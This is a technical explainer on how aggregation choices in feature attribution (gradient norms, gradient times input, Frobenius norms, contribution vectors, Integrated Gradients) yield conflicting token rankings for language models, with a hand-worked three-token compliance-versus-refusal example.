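# How aggregation choices turn one internal influence map into conflicting attributions

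## What an influence map is and why it has to be reduced

Feature attribution methods, also called input salience methods, score each piece of a model's input by how much it mattered to the output. For a language model, the pieces are tokens, which are words or fragments of words. People use these scores to check whether a classifier relies on the wrong words, whether a made-up fact in a summary came from the source document, or which part of a prompt triggered a harmful answer.

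Software first computes an influence map, which contains a vector or matrix for every token describing how that token affects the output. A rule called the reduction (many papers say aggregation) then turns each vector or matrix into one number. The resulting list of numbers is the attribution.

The choice of reduction alone can move a token from the top of a ranking to the bottom. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) gives an example using BERT, a widely used text classifier, and SST2, a dataset of short film-review sentences labelled positive or negative. Scoring each token by the length (L2 norm) of its gradient ranks "eastwood" first, while scoring by the dot product of the gradient and the token's embedding, a method known as gradient times input, ranks it last. A developer who suspected the model of tying particular names to a label could not tell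 whether this example counted for or against the suspicion. A blog post of the same title (Filippova and Ebert, 2022) lists the way a gradient vector is reduced to a scalar among the details that matter.

Both calculations are correct. *Salience Maps for Text*, the documentation for the Learning Interpretability Tool used for the figure, notes that the gradient norm has no sign, while gradient times input does. A negative gradient-times-input score suggests that removing the token would raise the model's confidence in the predicted class. A token can have both a large gradient norm and a negative gradient-times-input score.

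### From tokens to a probability

A language model represents each token in its vocabulary with a vector of $d$ numbers, called the token's embedding. The embedding at position $t$ is $x_t$. In Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model from Meta, $d$ is 3,072. The embeddings pass through a stack of layers, each with two parts. An attention block gives every position a weighted mix of vectors from other positions, and a feedforward network then works on each position separately. Each part adds its result to the vector already at that position, and normalisation steps rescale the vectors. The stack's output at the last position is the final hidden state $y$, which also has $d$ numbers.

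In the notation of Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, the whole computation is

$$y = f(x_1,\dots,x_T), \qquad z = Wy, \qquad p = \mathrm{softmax}(z).$$

The unembedding matrix $W$ has one row $w_c$ for each token $c$ in the vocabulary. The vector $z$ contains the logits, which are raw scores for each possible next token. The logit of token $c$ is the dot product $z_c = w_c \cdot y$. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities $p_c = e^{z_c} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. A classifier such as BERT has a small classification head in place of $W$ and scores labels instead of tokens, but the rest is the same.

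### Three influence maps

The fullest local description of what a token does to the output is its Jacobian block,

$$J_t = \frac{\partial y}{\partial x_t},$$

a $d \times d$ matrix. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the rate at which coordinate $i$ of the final hidden state changes as coordinate $j$ of the embedding changes. If someone nudges the embedding by a small vector $\delta$, the hidden state moves by roughly $J_t\delta$. For Llama 3.2 3B that makes about 9.4 million numbers per token. Matrices have no natural order from less to more important, and neither do vectors, so nobody can rank tokens without first choosing a rule that gets down to one number.

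The full block is also expensive. It takes $d$ backward passes through the network, as Liu and colleagues note, and most researchers never compute it. They pick one scalar output instead, $s = v \cdot y$ for some vector $v$, and take its gradient. By the chain rule,

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_t} = v^{\top} J_t,$$

and a single backward pass delivers this for every token at once. With $v = w_c$ the scalar is the logit of token $c$. A gradient is therefore a Jacobian block that someone has already projected onto an output direction. Whatever the block held about other directions is gone before the question of norm or dot product comes up. Even the choice between explaining a logit and explaining a probability is a choice of direction: for $p_c$ the chain rule gives $v = p_c\,(w_c - \sum_j p_j w_j)$, the row for $c$ minus the probability-weighted average of all the rows, times a constant.

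Contribution vectors start from a different idea. Instead of asking how the output would move, they split the representation that the model actually produced into one part per input token:

$$y = \sum_t c_t.$$

*DecompX* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2023) builds such a split layer by layer. At the embeddings, each position's vector belongs wholly to its own token. Attention then mixes positions. If the attention weights are held at their computed values, this mixing is a weighted sum, so each token's share can be followed through it. Normalisation divides by a number that can be held constant in the same way. The feedforward network is harder to handle because a nonlinear function of a sum does not split into a sum. DecompX replaces the activation function with a straight line through the origin, whose slope is the function's output divided by its input. The line matches the function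 at the value the model computed, so the parts still add up to its output.

Other ways of splitting also sum to the right total. *DePass* (Hong, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) keeps each neuron's output and divides it among the tokens with a softmax over how strongly each token's share excites the neuron. Take a neuron that outputs its input when positive and zero otherwise, and suppose that token A supplies +3 and token B supplies −1. The neuron's output is 2. The DecompX rule gives A a share of 3 and B a share of −1, while the DePass rule gives A about 1.96 and B about 0.04. Both pairs sum to 2, but B's contribution is negative under DecompX and slightly positive under DePass. Bias terms belong to no token, so how to treat them is another choice. *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions* (2023) keeps them in a separate "bias-like"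 term, whereas Modarressi and colleagues also offer a version that divides them among the tokens. Checking that the parts sum to the right total helps catch arithmetic errors, but it does not identify one decomposition as the true one.

One can turn a contribution vector into a score by taking its norm or by projecting it onto an output direction. Hong and colleagues use projection. Each token's score, $w_c \cdot c_t$, is its share of the logit of $c$, and the shares sum to that logit. For a prompt about an artist who lives in Berlin, to which the model outputs "Germany", the token "capital" scores 5.27 and "Berlin" scores 3.48.

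The three maps leave different amounts of work to the reduction:

| Influence map | Per token | Output direction | Input side |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian block $J_t$ | $d \times d$ matrix | still open | still open |
| Gradient of a scalar $v^{\top}J_t$ | vector of length $d$ | settled by $v$ | still open |
| Contribution vector $c_t$ | vector of length $d$ | still open | settled by the decomposition |

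### The detached Jacobian

In a transformer, multiplying each Jacobian block by its embedding does not give contribution vectors that add up to the output, so $\sum_t J_t x_t$ does not equal $y$. The Swish activation function, $x \cdot \mathrm{sigmoid}(x)$, shows why. At $x = 2$ its value is 1.76, but its slope is 1.09, so slope times input is 2.18. The excess comes from the part of the slope that is due to the sigmoid factor changing with $x$.

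Golden, in *Equivalent Linear Mappings of Large Language Models*, removes it. Each operation in the models he studies has the form $A(x)\cdot x$, a factor that depends on the input times the input itself. Golden freezes the factor at its computed value and differentiates only through the remaining $x$. In a normalisation step the frozen factor is the divisor, in attention it is the softmax weights, and in the activation function it is the nonlinear gate. For Swish at $x=2$ the frozen slope is 0.88, and 0.88 times 2 is 1.76, as it should be. (That is also the slope of the DecompX line.) The result is a "detached" Jacobian $J_t^{+}$, one matrix per token, with

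$$y = \sum_t J_t^{+} x_t.$$

The freezing changes only the derivative, so the model's output stays the same. On Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models of up to 14 billion parameters, the sum reproduced the final hidden state with a relative error below $10^{-13}$ in double precision. An earlier version, *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025), reported about $10^{-6}$ in single precision, so the remaining error looks like rounding. The method requires linear layers without bias terms, a condition many open models meet.

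The word "locally" in that earlier title overstates how widely the equation holds. It holds at the exact input for which Golden computed the matrices, and he writes that the matrices would be extremely different a short distance away. The detached Jacobian therefore accounts for the output the model gave, but it is a poor guide to what the model would have done if a word in the input were different. Freezing the attention weights also leaves out any influence a token has by changing where other positions attend. Hong and colleagues, who freeze attention scores too, count the removal of such second-order effects as an advantage. It is an advantage for exact sums, but it may not be for finding the phrase that redirected a model's behaviour.

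Golden also found that the matrices have very low rank. A singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces, each of which maps one input pattern to one output direction with a strength $S_i$. The stable rank, $\sum_i S_i^2 / S_{\max}^2$, is close to 1 when one piece dominates. Over 100 short phrases, the average for the first token was 1.01 in Qwen 3 4B and 1.06 in Llama 3.2 3B. One input pattern, one output direction and one strength therefore closely approximate that token's matrix in Llama, which has 9.4 million entries.

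The choice of reduction can change how tokens rank because different tokens push along different output directions. If they all pushed along the same one, a new direction $v$ would multiply every score by a common factor, which would either preserve the ranking or reverse it. For the phrase "The bridge out of Marin is the", late in Qwen 3 14B, the main output direction of the first token decodes to words like "only" and "first", and that of the second token to "bridge" and its variants. Projecting onto "only" will therefore favour different tokens than projecting onto "bridge".

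Scoring tokens by the size of their matrices can also mislead. Golden reports that the first token has the largest singular values in each model he plots. In Llama, that token is a beginning-of-text marker, so ranking tokens by the largest singular value of their matrices would put a marker the user never typed at the top.

### The choices inside a reduction

A reduction that looks like one step usually bundles several decisions. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that attribution scores for text-generating models have no fixed meaning until the analyst states which model score they explain, what stays fixed, which output is the target, how the model generates, and which tokens may receive a score. Some of those decisions come before the influence map. The ones that bear on getting from the map to a list of scores are these:

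- The output direction $v$. It can stand for one logit, for the difference between two logits, or for some property of the whole distribution, as in *Jacobian Scopes*.
- The input-side rule. A gradient still has $d$ numbers per token. Modarressi and colleagues list the L1 norm, the L2 norm and the mean as rules in use, and gradient times input takes the dot product with the embedding.
- The sign. A norm discards it and a dot product keeps it. An analyst can also compute a signed score and then take its absolute value, which is a separate decision even though it often goes unmentioned.
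- Layers. One can reduce to scalars inside each layer and chain the scalars together, or carry whole vectors to the end and reduce once. Modarressi and colleagues object to the early reduction because it throws away directions that later layers would have used.
- Output tokens. An answer of twenty tokens has twenty predictions behind it, each with its own map. The log-probability of the whole answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, but an analyst may care about only one of them.
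- Word pieces. The gradient methods in the Learning Interpretability Tool score the fragments that the model's tokenizer produces. A score for a whole word needs a further rule, such as the sum, the mean or the maximum.

For the last three, it can matter whether one adds the vectors before or after scoring them. The order doesn't change the total for dot products with a fixed vector, but it can for norms. For example, two contribution vectors of length 3 that point in opposite directions have norms that sum to 6, but the vectors sum to zero.

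### Measuring how far two rankings differ

Norms and signed products come on different scales, so researchers usually compare the order of the tokens and leave the raw scores aside. Spearman's rank correlation does this for the full list. With $n$ tokens, no ties, and $d_i$ now standing for the difference between token $i$'s two ranks,

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}.$$

Spearman correlation is 1 for identical orders, −1 for exact reversal, and near 0 for unrelated ones. Top-$k$ overlap is the fraction of the top $k$ tokens that two rankings share. Nguyen reports Spearman correlation and top-5 overlap. The precision@$k$ of Bastings and colleagues is the same kind of fraction, except that one of the two sets contains tokens they had planted and knew to be decisive.

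Both measures can indicate moderate agreement even when the one token that matters has moved a long way. Suppose two reductions rank the ten tokens of a sentence in the same order, except that the token ranked first by one is ranked last by the other. The remaining nine tokens each move up one place, the squared differences sum to 90, and $\rho$ is 0.45. The top-3 overlap is two thirds. An average over many sentences could hide many reversals like that of "eastwood".

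The figures also depend on how the analyst ranks negative scores. If "eastwood" had the most negative product in its sentence, and that product was also the largest in absolute value, ranking by absolute value would move the word from last place to first. Both reductions would then give it the same rank, even though the gradient had not changed.

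## A worked example with three tokens and two possible outputs

One can reproduce reversals like that of "eastwood" by hand, in a model with three input tokens and two possible outputs. Output A is harmful compliance and output B is refusal. Each embedding has two coordinates, and the logits are

$$\begin{pmatrix} z_A\\ z_B\end{pmatrix} = J_1x_1+J_2x_2+J_3x_3+\begin{pmatrix}3\\-5\end{pmatrix},$$

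with

$$J_1=\begin{pmatrix}1&0\\4&0\end{pmatrix},\quad J_2=\begin{pmatrix}3&0\\2&0\end{pmatrix},\quad J_3=\begin{pmatrix}0&2\\0&-2\end{pmatrix},$$

$$x_1=\begin{pmatrix}3\\0\end{pmatrix},\quad x_2=\begin{pmatrix}-2\\1\end{pmatrix},\quad x_3=\begin{pmatrix}1\\1\end{pmatrix}.$$

For simplicity, we let the final hidden state be the pair of logits, so the unembedding matrix is the identity. The output direction $v=(1,0)$ gives the logit of A, and $v=(1,-1)$ gives the logit of A minus the logit of B, a contrastive score.

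The three products $J_tx_t$ are (3, 12), (−6, −4) and (2, −2). Adding them to the bias gives logits of 2 for A and 1 for B, so A has probability 0.73 and the model most likely complies.

Parts of this set-up have counterparts in published work. Its sum of matrices times embeddings has the form that Golden found for real models, whose matrices are also close to rank one. The score A minus B is similar to the compliance-minus-refusal logit margin that *Beyond Attack Success Rate* (2026) uses to diagnose safety failures, which is computed from fixed lists of 21 compliance entries and 26 refusal entries. The unrealistic part is that $J_1$, $J_2$ and $J_3$ stay the same for every input, whereas Golden's matrices change with the input.

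### Five reductions of one map

The Frobenius norm of a matrix is the square root of the sum of its squared entries, so it measures the size of the whole Jacobian block. For each token, the gradient of A is the top row of its block, and the gradient of A minus B is the top row minus the bottom row. A signed product is one of these gradients times the input.

| Token | Frobenius norm | Gradient norm, A | Gradient norm, A − B | Signed product, A | Signed product, A − B |
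|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | **4.12** | 1 | 3 | **3** | −9 |
| 2 | 3.61 | **3** | 1 | −6 | −2 |
| 3 | 2.83 | 2 | **4** | 2 | **4** |

The A-minus-B columns follow the contrastive gradient norm and contrastive gradient times input, which *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations* (Yin and Neubig, 2022) defines for language models. The paper uses the L1 norm, which sums absolute values. The L2 norm gives the same numbers in this example because every gradient has a single nonzero entry.

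Each token comes first in one of the three norm columns. The orders are 1-2-3, 2-3-1 and 3-1-2, and the Spearman correlation between any two of them is −0.5. Averaging the ranks gives every token a 2, so it doesn't settle the order. The signed product for A minus B gives the order 3-2-1, the reverse of the Frobenius order.

### Deleting each token in turn

Yin and Neubig also define a contrastive erasure score, which sets one token's embedding to zero and records how far the contrastive score falls. In the example this gives:

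| Embedding set to zero | Logit of A | Logit of B | A − B | Probability of A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.73 |
| token 1 | −1 | −11 | 10 | 0.99995 |
| token 2 | 8 | 5 | 3 | 0.95 |
| token 3 | 0 | 3 | −3 | 0.05 |

The model refuses only when token 3 is removed. Both A-minus-B reductions in the table rank that token first. The signed product also predicts the size of every change. Removing token 3 lowers A minus B by 4, removing token 1 raises it by 9, and removing token 2 raises it by 2.

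The signed product for A alone ranks token 1 highest, with a score of 3. This is correct for the logit of A, because deleting token 1 lowers that logit by exactly 3. But the deletion also lowers the logit of B, the refusal, by 12, so someone who cut token 1 to prevent the harmful answer would make that answer almost certain. Nguyen lists auditing a harmful generation among the uses of attribution, and such an audit tries to find which part of the input triggered the generation. The logit of A isn't enough to determine this, because whether the model complies also depends on the logit of B.

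Explaining the probability of A would have avoided the mistake. With only two outputs, the output direction for that probability is $p_A\,p_B\,(w_A-w_B)$, which is the A-minus-B direction times 0.20. Every score shrinks by the same factor, so the order doesn't change. In a vocabulary of many thousands of tokens, the probability of one token depends on all the others, so its direction no longer matches a single contrast.

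Taking absolute values can also mislead. Token 1 has the largest A-minus-B product in absolute terms, at 9, and the largest effect on the decision, but it pushes toward refusal. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) left absolute-gradient maps out of their comparison in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* because the absolute value hides whether evidence counts for or against the output.

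Instead of deleting a token, someone could move a single embedding slightly in any direction to make the two logits equal. Liu and colleagues prove that the gradient norm gives the largest shift that a nudge of fixed length can produce. The logits differ by 1, so token 3 needs a nudge of length 0.25, token 1 needs 0.33, and token 2 needs 1. For this question, the A-minus-B gradient norm ranks the tokens correctly as 3-1-2, while the signed product puts tokens 1 and 2 in the wrong order.

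### Why the full norm ranks the decisive token last

Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida (2019), in *Robust Learning with Jacobian Regularization*, write the squared Frobenius norm as a sum of squared gradient lengths, one for each direction in a set of perpendicular unit directions that spans the output space:

$$\|J_t\|_F^2=\sum_{e}\|e^{\top}J_t\|^2 .$$

Any such set gives the same total. For two outputs, a convenient choice is the difference $(1,-1)/\sqrt2$ and the sum $(1,1)/\sqrt2$. The softmax depends only on the difference between the logits, so raising both by the same amount doesn't change the probabilities.

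| Token | Squared Frobenius norm | Part along A − B | Part along A + B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 | 4.5 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 13 | 0.5 | 12.5 |
| 3 | 8 | 8 | 0 |

Most of the influence of tokens 1 and 2 raises or lowers both logits together, which doesn't affect the choice between compliance and refusal. Token 3 affects only the difference between the logits. The full norm combines both kinds of influence and ranks token 3 last.

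Hoffman and colleagues also show that the squared norm equals the number of outputs times the average squared gradient length over random output directions. This makes it suitable for their purpose of training image classifiers whose outputs all stay stable under perturbation. But an auditor is interested in a particular output, and gradients in other directions can dominate the average.

Switching from Jacobian blocks to contribution vectors would not fix this. The contribution vectors are the products $J_tx_t$, and their lengths are 12.37, 7.21 and 2.83, so the tokens again rank 1-2-3.

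### When a norm and a signed product agree

Write $g_t=v^{\top}J_t$ for the gradient along a chosen output direction. The signed product is then

$$g_t\cdot x_t=\|g_t\|\;\|x_t\|\cos\theta_t ,$$

where $\theta_t$ is the angle between the gradient and the embedding. The norm reduction keeps the factor $\|g_t\|$ and drops the other two. For A minus B the factors are:

| Token | Gradient length | Embedding length | Cosine | Signed product |
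|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3 | −1 | −9 |
| 2 | 1 | 2.24 | −0.89 | −2 |
| 3 | 4 | 1.41 | 0.71 | 4 |

Let $k_t=\|x_t\|\cos\theta_t$. If $k_t$ is the same positive number for every token, the two reductions rank the tokens identically, and if it is the same negative number, they rank them in opposite orders. If $k_t$ varies across tokens, the rankings can still match, but they don't have to.

Take two tokens $i$ and $j$ that both have positive $k$, where $i$ has the longer gradient. The signed product puts $j$ ahead exactly when

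$$\frac{\|g_i\|}{\|g_j\|}<\frac{k_j}{k_i}.$$

For the logit of A, token 3's gradient is twice as long as token 1's, but $k$ is 3 for token 1 and 1 for token 3, so token 1 ranks higher, with a signed product of 3 against 2. A token with negative $k$ ranks below every token with positive $k$, however long its gradient. Token 2 therefore ranks last by signed product for A even though it has the longest gradient, the same pattern as "eastwood".

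The length factor alone can reverse a ranking, even in a linear model. Ancona and colleagues use a linear forecast of capital, $C=1.05\,x_1+10\,x_2$, where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are two investments. The gradient ranks the second investment far ahead. But with \$100,000 in the first and \$1,000 in the second, gradient times input is \$105,000 for the first and \$10,000 for the second, so the first ranks ahead. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) state in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?* that for any linear model, plain gradients return the weights, while gradient times input, integrated gradients (which average the gradient along a path from a baseline) and deletion all return the weights times the input.

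In language models the embedding lengths do vary, though not wildly. Zhang, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?*, measured them in several open models. In Qwen3.8-27B the median length for ordinary tokens runs from 0.78 to 1.11 depending on how common the token is, and vocabulary rows that never received training sit near 0.23. Between typical tokens, then, length alone can swap only pairs whose gradients are within a factor of about 1.4 of each other. (In MiniCPM5-2B the unused rows are exactly zero, so such a token would get a signed product of zero whatever its gradient.)

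The cosine can vary much more. If a gradient were unrelated to the embedding, the cosine in the 3,072 dimensions of Llama 3.2 3B would typically have a magnitude of about 0.02 and be equally likely to be positive or negative. Real gradients may not behave like random vectors, but a modest alignment in one token and none in another would outweigh the differences in length that Zhang and colleagues found.

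### When norms agree with one another

Suppose that every Jacobian block is a multiple of one matrix, $J_t=\alpha_tM$. Then

$$\|v^{\top}J_t\|=|\alpha_t|\,\|v^{\top}M\| \quad\text{and}\quad \|J_t\|_F=|\alpha_t|\,\|M\|_F .$$

Both scores rank the tokens by $|\alpha_t|$ for any output direction $v$, unless $v^{\top}M=0$, in which case all tokens tie at zero. The signed products $\alpha_t\,v^{\top}Mx_t$ can give a different order because the embeddings $x_t$ differ.

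For a single pair of tokens one can state the exact condition. The squared gradient norm is $v^{\top}J_tJ_t^{\top}v$, so token $i$ scores at least as high as token $j$ in every direction if and only if the matrix $J_iJ_i^{\top}-J_jJ_j^{\top}$ has no negative eigenvalue. For tokens 1 and 2 the difference is

$$J_1J_1^{\top}-J_2J_2^{\top}=\begin{pmatrix}-8&-2\\-2&12\end{pmatrix}.$$

Token 2 ranks first when the direction is the logit of A because of the −8, and token 1 ranks first when the direction is the logit of B because of the 12.

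Agreement between rankings is especially fragile when the blocks have rank one. Such a block has the form $J_t=u_tr_t^{\top}$, with one output pattern $u_t$ and one input pattern $r_t$, and its gradient norm is $|v\cdot u_t|\,\|r_t\|$. A token therefore scores zero when the output direction $v$ is perpendicular to its output pattern. In the example, the output patterns are (1, 4), (3, 2) and (2, −2). With $v=(4,-1)$, token 1, which ranks first by Frobenius norm, has a gradient norm of 0, while tokens 2 and 3 both score 10. Whenever two tokens have output patterns that are not parallel, some direction ranks the first token above the second and another ranks the second above the first. Golden's matrices are only approximately of rank one, so a real token's score would shrink without reaching zero.

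### Why the match with deletion is exact only here

The model in this example is affine, meaning its output is a fixed linear function of the embeddings plus a constant. Setting $x_t$ to zero removes only $J_tx_t$ from the output, so the score along $v$ falls by exactly $v^{\top}J_tx_t$, the signed product. Deleting several tokens at once removes the sum of their products. For example, deleting tokens 1 and 2 raises A minus B by 11, from 1 to 12. Gradient times input gives each input a single number, which cannot describe how inputs interact. Ancona and colleagues prove that it predicts the effect of deleting every possible subset of inputs if and only if the model behaves linearly.

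A single normalisation step is enough to break the match. Suppose that the model divides its two final numbers by their root mean square before reading them as logits, much as Llama normalises its last vector before unembedding. The divisor is 1.58 and A minus B becomes 0.63. The signed products for A minus B and the actual falls under deletion are now:

| Token | Signed product | Signed product, divisor frozen | Actual fall in A − B |
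|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −7.97 | −5.69 | −0.65 |
| 2 | 0.76 | −1.26 | 0.18 |
| 3 | 2.28 | 2.53 | 2.05 |

The order is still 3-2-1 in every column, but the signed product overstates the effect of token 1 twelvefold. Deleting that token changes the vector before normalisation from (2, 1) to (−1, −11) and increases the divisor from 1.58 to 7.81. A gradient taken at the original input is a poor approximation for a change that large. The signed products of the three tokens and the bias also sum to zero instead of 0.63, because scaling the whole vector leaves the normalised output unchanged.

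*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes the same effect among the components of a transformer. When removing a component shrinks the summed vector, the normalisation amplifies what remains. Ordinary gradients include that compensation and so underestimate the component's importance. To correct this, the paper treats the divisor as a constant in the backward pass, as Golden also does. This isolates the component's direct contribution, but actually deleting a component changes the divisor, and in the example, holding it constant gives token 2 the wrong sign.

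For real models, the signed product therefore estimates the effect of deletion, and its accuracy depends on the size of the intervention. *Every Token Leaves a Ripple in the Stream of Thought* (Zhao, He and colleagues, 2026) uses the same kind of product, gradient times internal state, to estimate how much a correct answer's log-probability would fall if a reasoning token's state were zeroed. Each estimate covers one layer at a time, because zeroing a token's states in all layers at once may compound the disruption.

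## Norms and signed products: what each one measures

For a fixed output direction $v$, each token has a gradient $g_t=v^{\top}J_t$ with $d$ entries. A small nudge $\delta$ to the token's embedding changes the score $s$ by about $g_t\cdot\delta$. The common rules for reducing $g_t$ to one number correspond to different nudges. A norm corresponds to the nudge of a given size that changes $s$ the most, and a signed product corresponds to the nudge that takes the token's embedding to zero.

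### The length of a gradient

Suppose that $\delta$ may point in any direction but may be no longer than $\varepsilon$. A dot product never exceeds the product of the two lengths (the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality), so

$$g_t\cdot\delta\;\le\;\|g_t\|_2\,\|\delta\|_2\;\le\;\varepsilon\,\|g_t\|_2 ,$$

and the nudge $\delta=\varepsilon\,g_t/\|g_t\|_2$ reaches the bound. This is the proof that Liu and colleagues give for their influence score. The L2 norm is therefore a worst case. Over random directions the average squared change is $\varepsilon^2\|g_t\|_2^2/d$, so with the 3,072 dimensions of Llama 3.2 3B the worst nudge moves the score about 55 times as far as a typical one. It also usually leads to a point in embedding space where no word lies, so a large norm doesn't imply that some other word in that position would change the output.

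The L1 norm has a similar meaning. If each coordinate may move by at most $\varepsilon$, the largest change is $\varepsilon\sum_k|g_{tk}|$, reached by moving every coordinate in the direction of its gradient's sign. The two norms can rank gradients differently. The gradient (3, 0) is larger than (2, 2) in L2 norm (3 against 2.83) but smaller in L1 norm (3 against 4). The L1 order also depends on the axes. After a 45-degree rotation, the same gradients become (2.12, −2.12) and (2.83, 0), which reverses their L1 order but leaves their L2 norms unchanged.

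Neither norm distinguishes a token that favours an output from one that opposes it, because $g_t$ and $-g_t$ have the same norm and the embedding $x_t$ doesn't appear in the formula. In the worked example, token 1 has the gradient (−3, 0) for A minus B and the embedding (3, 0), so its presence lowers the score by 9. If its embedding were (−3, 0), its presence would raise the score by 9, but the gradient norm would still be 3.

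A small norm is also weak evidence that a token doesn't matter. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example $f(x)=1-\mathrm{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. The function rises from 0 at $x=0$ to 1 at $x=1$, then stays flat. At $x=2$ the gradient is zero, so every norm of it is too, yet setting $x$ to zero would change the output from 1 to 0.

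### The signed product as an estimate of removal

The nudge $\delta=-x_t$ turns the token's embedding into the zero vector. To second order, the score then falls by

$$s(x_t)-s(0)\;\approx\;g_t\cdot x_t-\tfrac12\,x_t^{\top}H_t\,x_t ,$$

where $H_t$ is the matrix of second derivatives with respect to $x_t$. Gradient times input is the first term, and it has the units of the score. When $s$ is a difference between logits, a product of 4 means an estimated 4 logits. The second term is the curvature that the estimate leaves out. In the flat example above the product is zero, so the signed product misses the effect of $x$ just as the norm does.

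A norm has different units, logits per unit of embedding length, so it depends on how the model stores its embeddings. Suppose a developer divides the second coordinate of every embedding by three and has the next layer multiply it by three again. The model's output stays the same for every text, but the second entry of every gradient triples. A token with the gradient (0, 2) now has (0, 6) and ranks above a token with (3, 0) in either norm. The signed products don't change, because the smaller coordinate offsets the larger gradient entry. They also stay the same if the embeddings are transformed by any invertible matrix $M$, because the embedding becomes $Mx_t$ and the gradient becomes $g_tM^{-1}$, so their product is still $g_t\cdot x_t$.

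Some analysts average entries instead of adding them. For gradient times input, this doesn't change the ranking, because the mean of the products $g_{tk}x_{tk}$ is $(g_t\cdot x_t)/d$, and $d$ is the same for every token.

The mean of the bare gradient is proportional to the effect of raising every coordinate of the embedding by the same amount, and nothing about a word corresponds to that shift. A gradient of (5, −5) has a mean of 0, so it ranks below (0.1, 0.1). In BERT, an equal shift of all coordinates has no effect, because the model adds word, position and segment embeddings and then applies a normalisation that subtracts the mean of the coordinates. In exact arithmetic, the entries of a gradient taken before that step sum to zero for every token, so ranking tokens by the computed mean only ranks their rounding errors. Larger gradients have larger rounding errors, and about half of the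 errors are positive, so the token with the largest gradient should come first a little under half the time. Bastings and colleagues measured a precision of 0.34 to 0.46 for this rule on BERT, which is compatible with that estimate.

### Integrated Gradients

To deal with flat regions, Sundararajan and colleagues average the gradient along a straight line from a baseline input $x'$ to the actual input $x$. With one score per token, their method, Integrated Gradients, is

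$$A_t=(x_t-x_t')\cdot\int_0^1 g_t\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\,d\alpha .$$

In the flat example, with a baseline of 0 and an input of 2, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second. The average is 0.5, and multiplying by 2 gives 1, the whole change in the output.

The scores always add up in this way, a property called completeness. Let $\varphi(\alpha)=s(x'+\alpha(x-x'))$. By the chain rule,

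$$\varphi'(\alpha)=\sum_t g_t\big(x'+\alpha(x-x')\big)\cdot(x_t-x_t').$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives $s(x)-s(x')=\sum_t A_t$. According to *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023), this equality gives the size and sign of a score their meaning. It let Sundararajan and colleagues report that, for one molecule, pairs of bonded atoms supplied 46% of the predicted activity and all other pairs −3%.

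Completeness holds only if the analyst adds up each token's coordinates with their signs. If the analyst takes a norm instead, the token scores generally don't sum to the difference in outputs, so their total can't be used to check the computation. The check is useful because software approximates the integral with a sum over points on the path. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 points were enough to approximate the integral within 5% for most of their models, but they used 100 to 1,000 for a translation system. They advise developers to compare the total of the scores with the difference in outputs and to add points if the two don't match.

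A norm also violates linearity, another of their axioms, which requires the attribution for a difference between two scores to equal the difference between the two attributions. In the worked example, token 3 has a signed product of 2 for A and −2 for B, so its signed product for A minus B is 4. Its gradient norm is 2 for both A and B, a difference of 0, but its norm for A minus B is 4. A reader can't recover the contrast between A and B from the two norms alone.

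Integrated Gradients scores are always relative to a baseline. The worked example is affine, so its gradients are the same all along the path, and with a baseline of zero the method returns the signed products for A minus B: −9, −2 and 4. Their sum, −7, is the change in A minus B from 8 (the bias alone, with all three embeddings at zero) to its actual value of 1. If the analyst instead uses a mask token with the embedding (0, 2) as the baseline at every position, the scores become −9, −2 and −4. Token 3, the only one that favoured compliance, now appears to oppose it. Token 3 favours compliance when compared with a zero vector and opposes it when compared with the mask token, so an auditor who doesn't know the baseline cannot interpret the sign.

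For text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend the zero embedding as the baseline. They argue that training tends to give unimportant words short embeddings, so a completely unimportant word would, in the limit, have an embedding of zero. They concede that this isn't a valid input. In their translation system, they zeroed the embedding of every token except the start and end markers. They also want the baseline to have a score near zero and carry no signal. Bastings and colleagues list the average embedding, the unknown-word token and the mask token as alternatives.

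With a path, it also matters whether we explain a logit or a probability. In the worked example, explaining the probability $p$ instead of A minus B only multiplied every score by the same factor, $p(1-p)$. Along a path, $p$ changes and so does this factor, which gives more weight to points where the model is undecided. This fits Bastings and colleagues' finding that the switch changed the results of Integrated Gradients but made little difference to the other gradient methods.

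A complete attribution can give a score of zero to an input that the output depends on. Sundararajan and colleagues consider $\min(x_1,x_2)$ with a baseline of (0, 0) and an input of (1, 3). Integrated Gradients gives $x_1$ a score of 1 and $x_2$ a score of 0 because $x_1$ is the smaller number all along the path. A method from economics that averages over the orders in which the inputs can be added gives each of them one half. Sundararajan and colleagues call the choice between these answers somewhat subjective. But setting either input to zero takes the output from 1 to 0. If a harmful answer needed two phrases together, a score of zero for one of them would mislead anyone looking for a phrase to remove.

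Liu and colleagues argue that the path Integrated Gradients follows from baseline to input causes problems in large language models. In one prompt, Llama 3.2 outputs "liberal" and their gradient norm highlights "Columbia", but Integrated Gradients gives high scores to the first tokens and obscures "Columbia". Near the baseline, all the embeddings are almost zero, which is unlike any input in training. The gradients there are large and fall off roughly exponentially from the first position onward. At intermediate points on the path, function words such as "and" often get the highest scores.

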